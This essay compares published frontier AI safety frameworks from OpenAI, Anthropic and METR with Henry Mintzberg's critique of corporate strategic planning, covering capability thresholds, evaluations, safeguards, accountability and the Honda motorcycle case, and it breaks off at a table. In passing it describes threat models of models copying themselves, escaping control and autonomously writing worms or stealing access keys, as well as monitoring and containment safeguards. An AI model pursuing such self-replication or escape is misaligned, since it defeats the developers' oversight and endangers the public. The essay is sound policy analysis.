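# Do Frontier AI Safety Frameworks Repeat the Failures of Strategic Planning?

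## What a frontier safety framework promises, and the question planning theory raises

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. Most developers, the companies that train these models, publish a policy on how they will manage the worst harms their models could cause. Such a policy is called a frontier safety framework, though companies use their own titles, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

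In a frontier safety framework, a developer describes an ability that its models do not yet have and commits in advance to what it will do once one of them has it. This commitment distinguishes a framework from a general statement of principles and makes it a kind of plan. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg, the best-known critic of planning, argued that formal corporate plans become rigid, depend on forecasts nobody can make, and separate the people who think from the people who act. The question is whether frontier safety frameworks go wrong in the same ways.

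### The parts of a framework

Most frameworks specify a threat, a capability threshold, an evaluation, a set of safeguards, a decision-maker and a rule for revision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example because it covers all six and is unusually explicit. OpenAI has since said, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it will revise the document.

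The threat is a causal account of how a model could contribute to a disaster. OpenAI's threshold is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks an ability closely only if the route to such harm is plausible and measurable, and the harm would be severe, impossible with older tools, and either immediate or irremediable. Three fields met these criteria in 2025: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the use of models to speed up AI research.

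A capability threshold is a level of ability, described in advance, at which stricter safeguards are due. OpenAI has two in each field. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. In biology, that means giving real help to a novice who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon. A model reaches "Critical" when it makes an unprecedented kind of threat possible. At Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, the threshold is a score above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Once a model passes it, Magic must add a full system of dangerous-capability tests to its policy before it develops the model much further. Microsoft uses verbal descriptions of low, medium, high and critical risk because, it says, the science is young and models differ.

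Nobody can test directly whether a model would help someone kill thousands of people, so developers rely on proxies called capability evaluations, which are tests or studies of whether a model has a dangerous ability. OpenAI starts with automated evaluations. For each one, staff set in advance a score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. If the advisers who review the results want more evidence, OpenAI adds "deep dives", such as expert attempts to misuse the model, laboratory studies or assessments by outsiders. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, because it wants to learn what a determined attacker could extract, but it still treats any single round of testing as a lower bound, since better prompts and tools may draw out more ability later. The finding on whether a model has crossed a threshold reflects both the scores and "holistic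 judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

Safeguards are the protections that a threshold triggers. To guard against malicious users, developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor what people ask of it, or reserve its strongest abilities for vetted customers. Other safeguards address the risk that a model takes harmful actions on its own, for instance by limiting its internet access or having a second AI system monitor it. Security controls make it harder to steal the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need to run a copy.

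At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group then studies the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may do so without the group's participation. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Changes to the framework follow much the same process, with the advisory group making a recommendation and leadership deciding. OpenAI reviews the framework's text at least once a year.

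### From a test result to a decision

A threshold and its safeguards form an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model reaches the threshold, the developer will have the stated safeguards in place or stop work. OpenAI's rule on Critical cybersecurity ability is a demanding example. A model qualifies if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only the goal.

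Suppose a model still in development scores above the preset marks on automated hacking tests. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which can find that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper study. The group asks for deeper study, so security experts test the model on a modern browser and an operating system. It finds unknown flaws in both and combines them into working attacks. With no numerical standards from OpenAI, the group must then decide whether results on two systems are enough evidence about "many", whether those systems were hardened enough to count, and how much the experts' help contributed.

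If the group concludes that the model is Critical, restrictions apply during development, even if OpenAI never planned to release it. OpenAI has promised to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, the halt ends once OpenAI has specified them, though a separate rule requires safeguards that actually reduce the risk sufficiently while development continues. Staff then prepare a Safeguards Report, in which they match each route to harm they have identified with a protection, give evidence that the protection works, and estimate the remaining risk. The group may recommend release, more testing, stronger safeguards or narrower access, and leadership decides. OpenAI first classified a model as Critical in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its Astra model had met the definition.

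The framework also has an escape clause that lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that the rival has done so, and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

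### Plans, patterns and three suspected failures

In *Patterns in Strategy Formation* (1978), Mintzberg defined a strategy as "a pattern in a stream of decisions", so a company can have a strategy that nobody wrote down. A deliberate strategy is a pattern of action that people intended beforehand and then carried out. If a developer writes that it will monitor all high-risk uses of a model, and a year later it does so, the monitoring is deliberate. An emergent strategy is a pattern that forms through action and learning without anyone intending it. Engineers who isolate one test machine after a mishap, and then another after the next, may end up with a containment strategy that appears in no plan. The Institute for Manufacturing's *Mintzberg's 5 Ps for Strategy* distinguishes the two by prior intention, but *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent* (Mintzberg and Waters, 1985) places real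 strategies along a continuum between them.

Developers intend their frameworks as deliberate strategy. The frameworks also come close to planning in the narrow sense that Mintzberg critiques in *Rethinking Strategic Planning*, which is a formal procedure, broken into clear steps, that produces an explicit and integrated set of decisions. But Mintzberg was writing about how companies choose a direction, and these developers do not describe their frameworks in his terms, so applying his critique to promises of self-restraint extends it. He complained that the purpose of a plan is "to render things inflexible", but inflexibility may be a virtue in a safety commitment, which has to hold when breaking it would be profitable. Showing that a framework is inflexible therefore does not prove that it has failed. Each suspected failure needs a test that could confirm or refute it.

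A rule is harmfully rigid when the people who apply it keep following it after they have good reason to think it wrong. If frameworks are rigid in this sense, we would expect thresholds and required safeguards to stay the same while the evidence behind them changes. We would also expect staff to spend effort on complying with the text when that effort would do more good elsewhere, and change to come late and all at once. If frameworks are not rigid, we would expect corrections to follow the evidence fairly quickly, in modest steps and with reasons that an outsider can assess. A long list of revisions is evidence against rigidity, though it does not show that the revisions were wise.

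The next suspicion is false precision, a claim to predict or measure more finely than anyone can. The sign would be a threshold that seems clear on paper but gives no clear answer when applied to a real model. Evaluators would disagree or fall back on impressions, and the developer might rewrite the definition after the model is built. If a threshold is as exact as it looks, two competent teams should reach the same verdict on the same model, and the tests should roughly predict how the model later behaves in use.

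Detachment from operations is a gap between the people who write the rules and the people who train, secure and run the models. Mintzberg thought that executives who rely on packaged data lose touch with the subject of their strategy. At a developer, signs of detachment would include serious trouble in an activity that the framework leaves out, or safeguards that exist in the document but not in the computer systems. Where the gap is small, a report from a training run or a security team should trigger the formal process, and the developer should soon add what staff learned to the framework. One surprise is weak evidence of detachment, because no document covers everything. It matters more whether the developer had reason to look for the problem beforehand, and how long it took to update the rules.

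### Fixed rules, flexible rules and accountability

A framework might pass all of these tests and still leave outsiders relying on the developer's own account. Accountability is the duty to explain conduct to someone who can check it and impose a consequence. So for any framework, one can ask who must explain the developer's conduct, who can check it, and what consequences follow a failure.

Like other companies, OpenAI says more about how its conduct will be checked than about what happens if it breaks its commitments. It promises to publish its test results and its reasons for each major release, with some redactions. Outside evaluators may examine a model if OpenAI thinks the case warrants it and suitable evaluators are available. Employees can report suspected breaches, and OpenAI promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if it finds that a report was right. METR collected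 passages on accountability from all twelve frameworks. In them, companies describe review boards, reports to directors and channels for staff complaints, but none specifies a penalty that the company itself would bear for breaking its word.

Accountability and good judgment start to conflict on the second question, who can check, because a flexible rule has a better chance of being right than a fixed one but is harder to check. Anyone with access to Magic's model could run the programming test and see whether it scored above 50%. But skill at programming puzzles may be a poor guide to danger, and Magic reserves the right to raise that threshold if evidence shows that more capable models are safe. Microsoft's verbal levels can reflect evidence that no single score would capture, but an outsider who disputes the company's choice between "medium" and "high" can offer little except a different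 opinion.

It can be hard to tell whether a company that changes a safety rule is fixing it or weakening it. Anthropic's policy required a round of evaluations every three months, and in 2024 the company finished one round three days late. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) says that the delay allowed better testing and posed minimal risk. The company then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The change may well have been sensible, since hurried tests can miss a model's abilities, but it also loosened a rule that the company had broken. Anthropic, and then its readers, could see the breach because the rule set a specific interval.

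### The opposite diagnosis

Many critics of the frameworks would find a worry about excessive rigidity odd, because they think the documents are too vague and too easy to change to bind anyone. Zach Stein-Perlman, an analyst who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, made this argument in the April 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Stein-Perlman thought the new version was clearly better than the old one but still "underspecified". Its passages on safeguards generally don't specify what level of assurance the safeguards must reach, so the whole "isn't much of a commitment". In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objected that the second version dropped the category of persuasion, the ability to change what people believe, for which the first version had a Critical threshold. Mowshowitz argued that the point of such a document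 is to track a risk long before it becomes a problem.

Much in the framework's text supports these critics. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk but does not say how much is sufficient. It describes its examples of safeguards as illustrative and warns readers not to treat them as a checklist. Other developers also leave themselves flexibility. By METR's count, all twelve frameworks provide for updates, while eight include conditions for halting the development of a model.

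If frameworks are too rigid, developers need more room to learn, but if they are too loose, more room makes matters worse. A single document could have both faults, defining too exactly where danger begins and too vaguely what must happen next. Where the two diagnoses conflict, the best available evidence is when developers change their rules. If a rule is too rigid, the developer changes it after it has been in force for some time and done visible damage. When rules are too easy to change, the developer rewrites them shortly before they would constrain it, or as soon as they do, and gives reasons that have more to do with cost or competitors than with new evidence about the risk.

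## Formal strategic planning and its critics, 1965 to the 2000s

The idea that a plan can restrict a company too much comes from the history of corporate planning. In 1965 Igor Ansoff, a mathematician and former Lockheed executive, published *Corporate Strategy*, the most influential early book on how a company could choose its direction by a formal procedure. Large companies built up planning departments over the next fifteen years, and many cut them back in the early 1980s. Mintzberg and Ansoff disagreed in print about whether a company should think a strategy through in advance or learn it by trying things. AI developers face a similar choice when they write down what they will do about dangerous models they have not yet built.

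### From objectives to budgets

Ansoff treated strategy as a matter of closing gaps. Mintzberg's *Rethinking Strategic Planning Part I* quotes at length a 1964 article in which Ansoff described a company that sets objectives, measures its current position against them, and looks for a strategy to reduce the difference. The company accepts a strategy that closes the gap. If a strategy closes only part of the gap, the company keeps it provisionally and looks for another to add. Suppose a manufacturer wants to earn $100 million a year within five years and expects to earn $70 million if nothing changes. It would provisionally keep a new product line expected to bring in $20 million and look for a way to earn the remaining $10 million.

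Other writers expanded this into an elaborate procedure. *Strategy Safari* (Mintzberg, Ahlstrand and Lampel, 2009) describes the standard version, using a 1969 model by the management professor George Steiner as an example. Staff first turn the company's goals into numbers. They forecast conditions outside the company and list its internal strengths and weaknesses. Next they lay out several strategies and compare them, mostly by financial measures such as return on investment. Once executives have picked one, planners break it down into a hierarchy of five-year, medium-term and one-year operating plans, and each division or department gets its own objectives and budget. Control means checking each unit's results against those objectives and that budget.

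At General Electric, then the company most famous for its planning, the 1980 planning cycle ran from January 3 to December 6. Steiner added a preliminary step to the procedure, the "plan to plan".

Mintzberg and his co-authors separate this system's strategies and programs, which settle in advance what people will do, from its objectives and budgets, which are used to measure afterwards how well they did it. In theory each part drives the other, but they doubt that companies ever made the connection, and they think much so-called strategic planning shrank to setting and checking numbers. A frontier safety framework has to make a similar connection, because a score on a capability evaluation has no effect until somebody changes how the company trains, guards or releases a model.

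### Mintzberg's three fallacies

A plan fixes a course of action in advance. Mintzberg argues that this makes sense only if a company can control its environment, predict how it will change, or safely assume that it will stay the same. Few companies control their environment. The changes that matter most to strategy are discontinuities, such as a new technology or a sudden rise in prices, and nobody can forecast those reliably. So a company with a detailed long-term plan has usually committed itself to a course that depends on knowledge it doesn't have. Mintzberg calls the belief that companies can know enough to plan this way the fallacy of predetermination.

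Mintzberg relies on Spyros Makridakis, a leading researcher on forecasting, who considered it "practically impossible" to forecast discontinuities and thought a company could at most be ready in a general way to react quickly. Makridakis and Robin Hogarth also found that forecasts of two years or longer were notoriously inaccurate. Mintzberg ridicules Ansoff's definition of a planning horizon as the period over which a company can forecast to within about 20%, asking how a company could know that. This is a little unfair, because a company with years of sales records can compare its old forecasts with the results and work out how quickly the error grows. But it can learn little from those records about events without precedent, which are the ones Mintzberg had in mind.

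The fallacy of detachment is the assumption that the people who formulate a strategy can be separated from the people who carry it out, as they are in formal planning. The formulators no longer see the work for themselves, so they depend on summaries. But new strategies tend to come from details that summaries leave out, so the formulators lack the knowledge they need. Mintzberg borrows a comparison from Mariann Jelinek, who studied planning at Texas Instruments and likened strategic planning to Frederick Taylor's time-and-motion studies of factory work, because both replaced individual judgment with a system. Jelinek thought this freed managers to make policy, but Mintzberg thinks it deprived them of the knowledge they needed to do so.

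Mintzberg's most dramatic case is the Battle of Passchendaele in 1917, where British commanders finished their plan before the fighting began and did not allow for the rain. He cites an account in which no senior officer visited the battlefield in four months, and the staff first ignored reports about the conditions, then ordered the reports stopped. About a quarter of a million British soldiers fell. Historians dispute how ignorant the staff were, and one battle can't establish a general rule about companies. But the case illustrates how planning can fail when the people who could change the plan don't use information that exists at the front.

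Mintzberg has a more systematic complaint about "hard data", the figures that planning systems collect and pass upward. *Strategy Safari*, which he co-wrote, lists four faults. Hard data leave out whatever is difficult to count, such as the mood in a factory. They lose detail as staff combine them. General Electric grouped its departments into business units and then the units into six sectors, and its chief executives could learn little about the company from the sector figures. Hard data also arrive late, because events take time to show up as trends. Finally, they are less reliable than they look. Ely Devons, who described the planning of British aircraft production in the Second World War, recalled that staff reached some figures by arbitrary assumption. Once somebody had put a number forward, nobody could prove it wrong, and it soon became the "agreed figure".

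Mintzberg allows that rumor and personal impressions can mislead too, but he still values them because they come early. A marketing manager who hears that a big customer has been lunching with a competitor can act on the rumor, while the sales report that confirms the loss comes too late.

Mintzberg gives most weight to the fallacy of formalization. A procedure works by analysis, dividing a task into steps and specifying each one. A new strategy requires synthesis, combining scattered facts and ideas into something new. Nobody has worked out the steps of synthesis, so no procedure can perform it. *The Fall and Rise of Strategic Planning* (Mintzberg, 1994) gives the example of Edwin Land, whose three-year-old daughter asked in 1943 why she couldn't immediately see the picture he had just taken of her. Within an hour, Land had conceived the Polaroid camera by connecting her question with what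 he knew about optics and chemistry. Mintzberg remarks that the planning diagrams contain no box for such an insight. He adds that planning writers never found out how managers actually made strategy, whereas Taylor had studied factory work before reorganizing it.

Mintzberg's argument is convincing about invention, but it applies less widely than his tone suggests. Plenty of valuable organizational work, such as aircraft maintenance, doesn't need new ideas each time, and following a procedure can work better than relying on inspiration. Mintzberg concedes part of this. He says analysis can supply the material for a synthesis and work out its consequences afterwards, and he objects only when people expect analysis to replace synthesis.

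### Control as an illusion and planning for show

Mintzberg argues that companies kept planning, even though it seldom produced strategies, because it met other needs. Executives of large, complicated companies wanted to feel in control, and a plan that assigned every unit a target made the company look controllable. Outsiders wanted reassurance too. Mintzberg (1994), in *Rethinking Strategic Planning Part II*, mentions investors who expect plans from companies about to sell shares, and governments that demand them from the hospitals they fund. These outsiders often care less about the plan's results than about the organization having gone through the process. Mintzberg calls this a form of control, "or at least the illusion of control".

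He calls it "planning for show" when a company makes plans because they look good. He considers it a proper use of a plan to tell outsiders what the company really intends so that they can help. The two can look identical from outside because both produce a well-written document. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know whether anyone inside the company had acted differently because of the plan.

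Studies of capital budgeting, in which divisions ask headquarters for money, suggest how planning can persist as a show. In theory, senior managers compare the expected returns of all proposals and fund the best. Mintzberg and colleagues cite research on Finnish and Swedish firms that routinely required projects to promise a 25% return and got about 7%. In another study, of three companies with a reputation for sophistication, someone described the presentation to one divisional board as "a con job". These companies kept the formal rule although the people who applied it had stopped expecting the results it required.

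### How Honda sold small motorcycles to Americans

Mintzberg argued instead that organizations find many of their strategies by acting. In 1985, Mintzberg and Waters distinguished intended, unrealized and realized strategy, in addition to deliberate and emergent strategy. Intended strategy is what leaders plan to do, and unrealized strategy is the part of that plan that the organization abandons or never manages to carry out. Realized strategy is what the organization ends up doing, and it combines deliberate and emergent strategy.

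Purely deliberate strategy is very rare because it requires leaders to have precise intentions, everyone in the organization to share them, and nothing outside to interfere. Purely emergent strategy is almost as rare because it requires consistent behavior with no intention behind it. Mintzberg and Waters therefore described mixed cases. In an "umbrella" strategy, leaders set boundaries and let others decide how to act within them. In a "process" strategy, leaders control matters such as hiring and structure, and leave the content of the strategy to others.

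Honda's entry into the United States became the standard example. In a 1975 report for the British government on the country's failing motorcycle industry, the Boston Consulting Group attributed Honda's success to low costs. It argued that Honda had sold so many small motorcycles in Japan that each one was cheap to produce, and that Honda used this advantage to enter foreign markets at the low end. Richard Pascale, a management scholar, later interviewed six Honda executives who had been involved and published their very different account in 1984.

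Honda's managers arrived in Los Angeles in 1959 with little money and no detailed strategy. If anything, they intended to sell to people who already rode motorcycles, and the company's founder, Soichiro Honda, had particular faith in the larger 250cc and 305cc bikes. This intended strategy soon failed. Americans rode farther and faster than the Japanese, and by the spring of 1960 the large bikes were leaking oil and their clutches were giving out.

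Meanwhile the staff had been running errands around Los Angeles on Honda's 50-cubic-centimeter Super Cub, and people kept asking about it. The managers had not promoted it because they feared that such a small machine would hurt their image among serious riders, but with the large bikes in trouble, they had little choice. The Super Cub sold well, often through sporting goods stores, to people who had never thought of buying a motorcycle. By 1964 nearly half of the motorcycles sold in the United States were Hondas.

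In Mintzberg and Waters's terms, Honda's decision to enter the American market and stay there was deliberate. Its plan to lead with large bikes went unrealized, at least for some years. The sale of small bikes to a new kind of customer was emergent, and it made up most of the realized strategy. This pattern soon became deliberate too, when Honda adopted the 1963 advertising slogan "You meet the nicest people on a Honda", which was aimed at those customers.

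Critics have disputed what this story proves. Pascale's witnesses were recalling events more than twenty years old, and they may have exaggerated how much they improvised and how lucky they were. Honda also had a real cost advantage. It had deliberately designed the Super Cub for the Japanese market and was already making it in great numbers, and without that the errands in Los Angeles would not have led to success in the American market. Michael Goold, a co-author of the 1975 report, argued that an industry in crisis had needed advice on what to do next, not a history of how Honda came to succeed. Mintzberg replied that by getting the history wrong, the consultants had misled the managers they advised into thinking that strategy came from analysis at a desk. By the end of the 1990s the argument was itself being studied, and Mair's *Learning from Japan* examined how rival strategy theorists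 had interpreted Honda.

Both accounts can be largely true. The consultants explained why Honda could sell small motorcycles at a profit, and Pascale explained how the company discovered that Americans would buy them. Honda's early failure did the company little harm, which matters for the argument about planning. Engineers in Japan redesigned the faulty parts within about a month, and Honda had other products to sell in the meantime.

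### Contingency plans, and what Mintzberg thinks plans are for

An if-then commitment resembles a contingency plan, since both specify a response to an event that may or may not happen. Mintzberg's *The Rise and Fall of Strategic Planning* (1994) discusses contingency planning under the fallacy of predetermination, as a proposed replacement for planning around a single forecast. Mintzberg thinks a flexible plan is a contradiction in terms, and he subtitles his section on flexible planning "Wanting Things Both Ways". He quotes the economist W. Arthur Lewis on why plans are hard to correct. Lewis says that planners fit thousands of figures together, so they can't change one without changing the rest, and they are seldom willing to do that much work again.

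*Strategy Safari* is less critical of scenario planning, in which managers imagine several different futures and ask how the company would fare in each. It raises practical difficulties. Planners need enough scenarios to cover the important possibilities but few enough to handle. Then they must decide whether to bet on the most likely future, prepare for several, or wait. But the book also describes how planners at Royal Dutch Shell anticipated the nature, though not the timing, of the sharp rise in oil prices in 1973. Pierre Wack, who described the exercise, found it harder to change how Shell's managers saw the world than to build the scenarios.

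Shell's success suggests that an if-then commitment avoids part of Mintzberg's objection. A developer that promises certain safeguards once a model can do a certain thing doesn't have to predict when that will happen. A framework's thresholds are also fairly independent of each other, so the developer can revise the one for biology without recalculating the one for cybersecurity. This makes the framework less brittle than the plans Lewis had in mind. But the developer must still have thought of the right danger, be able to recognize the trigger when it comes, and have a working response by then.

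Mintzberg still sees a use for formal plans, but he thinks "strategic planning" should have been called strategic programming, because its useful function is to work out the consequences of a strategy that a company already has. For him, this means codifying the strategy in clear terms, breaking it down into specific programs, and changing budgets and routines to carry them out. At a supermarket chain he studied with a colleague, the leader had already decided to expand into shopping centers, and planning settled how many stores to open and when. Mintzberg warns that even good codification loses something, because a precise directive can't carry all the qualifications of the idea behind it.

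Programming suits an organization that has a workable strategy, a stable environment and many complicated operations to coordinate. Mintzberg gives airlines, with their intricate schedules, as an example. He thinks programming can do harm in less settled conditions, because it removes the flexibility people need to learn. He warns that organizations can formalize a promising pattern before they know whether it is any good.

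Plans are also useful for communication and control. People in an organization can learn from them what others will be doing, and managers can compare what they expected with what happened. But if managers use that comparison only to correct their staff, they may never notice that the plan itself was wrong. Mintzberg and colleagues cite Michael Goold and John Quinn, who argued in 1990 that a gap between plan and result should also lead managers to question the plan's assumptions. When Goold and Quinn surveyed the 200 largest companies in Britain, only 11% claimed to have a fully developed system of this sort.

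### The case for planning

Ansoff (1991), in *Critique of Henry Mintzberg's 'The design school'*, answered an article in which Mintzberg had attacked the idea that executives should design a strategy first and carry it out afterwards. Ansoff judged the attack flawed in both method and fact, and held that Mintzberg's claims about how companies behave didn't match observable current practice. He argued that trial and error works when the environment changes slowly, because a company has time to make mistakes and learn from them. When the environment changes quickly, the company may learn too late to take an opportunity or prevent damage. Ansoff's case for thinking ahead was that it lets a company rule out bad options without trying them and begin to respond before it has to.

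Mintzberg used Honda as evidence in his reply to Ansoff, *Learning 1, Planning 0*. Both men saw rapid change, but Mintzberg thought it made forecasts worse and planning therefore less useful, while Ansoff thought it made late reactions more damaging and foresight therefore more valuable. Both could be right, in which case a company has to prepare for events it can't predict well and needs plans that are easy to correct.

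By the early 1990s, researchers had enough studies of planning and performance to pool the results. In 1991 Brian Boyd combined 29 samples covering nearly 2,500 organizations and, as Pyzdek reports, concluded that the overall effect of planning on performance was "very weak". Boyd also thought that poor measurement had led researchers to underestimate the effect. In 1994 Chet Miller and Laura Cardinal analyzed 26 studies and found that planning did improve performance. They attributed most of the conflict between earlier studies to differences in method. The average correlations were small, roughly between 0.1 and 0.2. At a correlation of 0.15, planning statistically accounts for only about 2% of the variation in performance.

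This evidence counts against strong claims on either side. Ansoff's followers had promised far more than a 2% effect. But Mintzberg and his co-authors write that researchers tried in a long series of studies to prove that planning pays and never did, which is too harsh if the average effect is small and positive. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because profitable companies can better afford planning departments. The average may well hide large differences between companies that plan well and those that plan only as a formality. In a 1994 passage that Pyzdek quotes, Mintzberg himself wrote that planning might suit larger organizations and mass production.

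Managers were dissatisfied too. According to Thinkers50's *Mintzberg On Strategic Planning*, the US Planning Forum found that only 25% of companies considered their planning processes effective. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Real Value of Strategic Planning*, one manager compared the annual process to a tribal ritual performed in the hope of some benefit nobody could name. Most companies kept planning anyway, but their systems differed from those of the 1970s.

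Robert Grant documented the change in a 2003 study of eight of the world's largest oil companies. The companies had kept their planning systems but loosened them. If Mintzberg was right about prediction, the violent swings in oil prices since 1973 should have given them every reason to give up planning. Corporate planning staffs had shrunk, and the managers who ran the businesses had taken over most of the planning. Documents were shorter and meetings less formal. Companies used scenarios or simple working assumptions instead of a single forecast of the oil price. Headquarters set the general direction and the limits, and the businesses proposed strategies within them. Grant called the result "planned emergence".

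The oil companies gave division heads more freedom to choose their actions but held them more directly accountable for results, including targets for costs, profits and safety. Grant also found that the new systems helped companies adapt but produced little innovation, which fits Mintzberg's view that even a good procedure doesn't generate new ideas.

Intel's move from memory chips to microprocessors shows the same mixture, but it began below top management. A textbook from Oregon State University describes how the move came about through many separate decisions in Intel's divisions and plants. It became official only when top management acknowledged it and declared it the company's strategy.

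### Where the comparison with safety frameworks weakens

The companies Mintzberg wrote about needed ideas that their competitors hadn't had, but a frontier safety framework mostly restricts what a developer may do in pursuing its chosen commercial strategy. Robert Simons, whose research on management control appears in *Strategy Safari*, called rules of this kind boundary systems and distinguished them from the systems that managers use to discover new strategies. A boundary doesn't have to be creative, so the fallacy of formalization applies only weakly to a framework's prohibitions.

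Mintzberg's criticism applies more strongly to the part of a safety framework that promises protection. A supermarket chain that programs its expansion already knows how to run a supermarket. A developer that promises to keep a highly capable model from escaping its control, or to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing it, may be promising something nobody yet knows how to do. In Mintzberg's terms, it would be programming a strategy before finding one, which he thought unwise even in ordinary business. He would suggest experimenting first and writing the plan later, but that is hard to accept when the experiments involve dangerous systems.

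The severity of failure matters most here, because people can learn by trial and error only if they survive the errors. Honda could replace a clutch, and General Electric could dismantle its planning system after a decade and carry on, but a disaster that kills thousands of people cannot be remedied in the same way. Ansoff's argument for foresight is much stronger when a company may not get a second attempt. Emergent learning still has a place, since developers can learn from laboratory tests, minor incidents and near misses if they look for them and take them seriously. However, some disasters may occur without any smaller incident beforehand.

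A developer that publishes a framework also makes promises to people outside the company. Outsiders usually lose little when a manufacturer quietly drops its five-year plan, but dropping a safety commitment may affect employees who joined because of it, governments that held back from regulating, and rivals that had matched it. Such a commitment is valuable partly because other people trust it to last, and every revision reduces some of that trust, even when the new rule is better. The companies Mintzberg wrote about rarely had to consider this loss of trust, although other fields have long dealt with the tension between fixed rules and discretion.

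Researchers cannot study safety frameworks the way Boyd or Miller and Cardinal studied planning, because there are too few frameworks and they all aim to prevent events that would be rare anyway. A year without a catastrophe is little evidence that a framework works, since the same would quite possibly happen under a useless one. Researchers have to look instead at how developers applied their rules and when they changed them.

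## Developers write thresholds in advance, 2023 and 2024

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023. A week later, the nonprofit behind the idea published a general proposal for such policies. OpenAI released a framework in December, and Google DeepMind released one in May 2024, four days before sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both believed that their current models were not yet capable of the dangers they described, so they were writing rules for future systems.

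### METR's proposal

The nonprofit METR, called ARC Evals until December 2023, described the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Much of it came from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A developer would state in advance how capable a model it could handle safely with its current protections, and at what point it would stop training or releasing more capable ones until the protections improved. It would also explain how it planned to catch early signs of danger, and how outsiders could tell whether it had kept its word.

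METR gave the example of a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work of making a biological weapon. The developer would have to stop users, including its own staff, from getting that help, or keep the model out of use even inside the company. It would also need security strong enough to prevent theft of the weights. Until it had that security, it would have to protect the weights as well as it could and build no more models with this ability. For some abilities, such as automating AI research, METR thought the necessary protections might depend on scientific advances that nobody could schedule, and that a developer might have to commit to an indefinite pause.

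METR hoped the proposal would appeal both to people who wanted to halt AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. The two groups disagreed about what future models would be able to do, but a conditional promise meant they didn't have to settle this in advance, because development would continue unless tests found dangerous abilities. METR acknowledged that this would work only if the tests were accurate. The science was very new, and METR wasn't sure that anyone could build tests that reliably caught early signs of these abilities without constant false alarms.

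### What the designers hoped to achieve

Anthropic described its original reasons for the policy in February 2026, when it published the third version. It had wanted a "forcing function" inside the company, expecting staff to build safeguards sooner if they could not launch or train a model without them. It had also wanted other developers to copy the policy, in what it called a race to the top. It had expected the thresholds to help people agree about risk, because a developer whose model crossed one could show the evidence to governments and competitors and urge them to act as well. Finally, Anthropic had known that some later safeguards, such as protection against misuse by states, would probably be beyond any single company, and had hoped that governments would see the danger by then and help.

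What Anthropic wrote in 2023 largely supports this account of its motives, which deserves some caution because it comes from the company itself, two and a half years later. In its first policy, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause in training. It also told the British government, in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, that it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies.

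METR had a more detailed idea of how the practice would lead to regulation. It hoped that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Outsiders would compare and criticize the policies while developers learned to run the tests and solved the practical problems. Regulators could then draw on working procedures and hire people who had used them. METR did not want voluntary policies to replace regulation, and it made this clearer in October 2023 after readers worried that people would see them as a substitute.

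Anthropic could achieve the first aim on its own. The last two depended on governments and competitors responding once the evidence arrived. Anthropic had forecast that they would, but later judged that forecast mostly wrong.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI fixed and what they left open

Anthropic based its scheme loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. It put its models at the time at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) and described the next level, ASL-3, in detail. One of the two ways a model could reach ASL-3 was to "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic stated this threshold only in words because it was still working out how to test for it.

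The other was to show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic published a test for this with five tasks, each of which would take a human expert about two to eight hours. In one, the model had to write a computer worm that spread to poorly protected machines. In another, it had to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's own service that stole customers' access keys. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, because Anthropic thought that developers could easily improve a model that succeeded 10% of the time. Passing half the tasks, in practice three of the five, would trigger ASL-3. Anthropic called the tasks placeholders and was almost certain that it would change them substantially.

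Anthropic also had to decide how often to test. It measured a model's growth in "effective compute", roughly the computing power that training the model would have taken without any improvements in technique. It promised to test at every fourfold increase, and aimed to set its warning mark where a model would still need a sixfold increase to become dangerous. A model that fell just short of the mark in one test would have nearly four times the effective compute at the mark by the next test. It could still grow by a factor of about 1.5 (six divided by four) before becoming dangerous, which would give staff time to run the tests while training continued. Setting the mark this way required Anthropic to know where the danger began and how fast ability grew with compute, and in 2023 nobody knew either with much confidence.

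OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defines four levels of risk, from Low to Critical, in each of four fields: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Some of the sixteen definitions include numbers. For instance, a model reaches Medium in cybersecurity if it more than doubles hackers' speed on important tasks. Others are much harder to apply. A model is Critical in persuasion if it can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

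OpenAI called its levels "speculative", and its sample scorecard had placeholders such as "X% vs Y%" in place of test results. It had defined even the most distant levels in words but hadn't published the scores that would separate them. Anthropic had published a trial version of one test and left the distant levels undefined.

| | Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | OpenAI's beta framework, December 2023 |
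|---|---|---|
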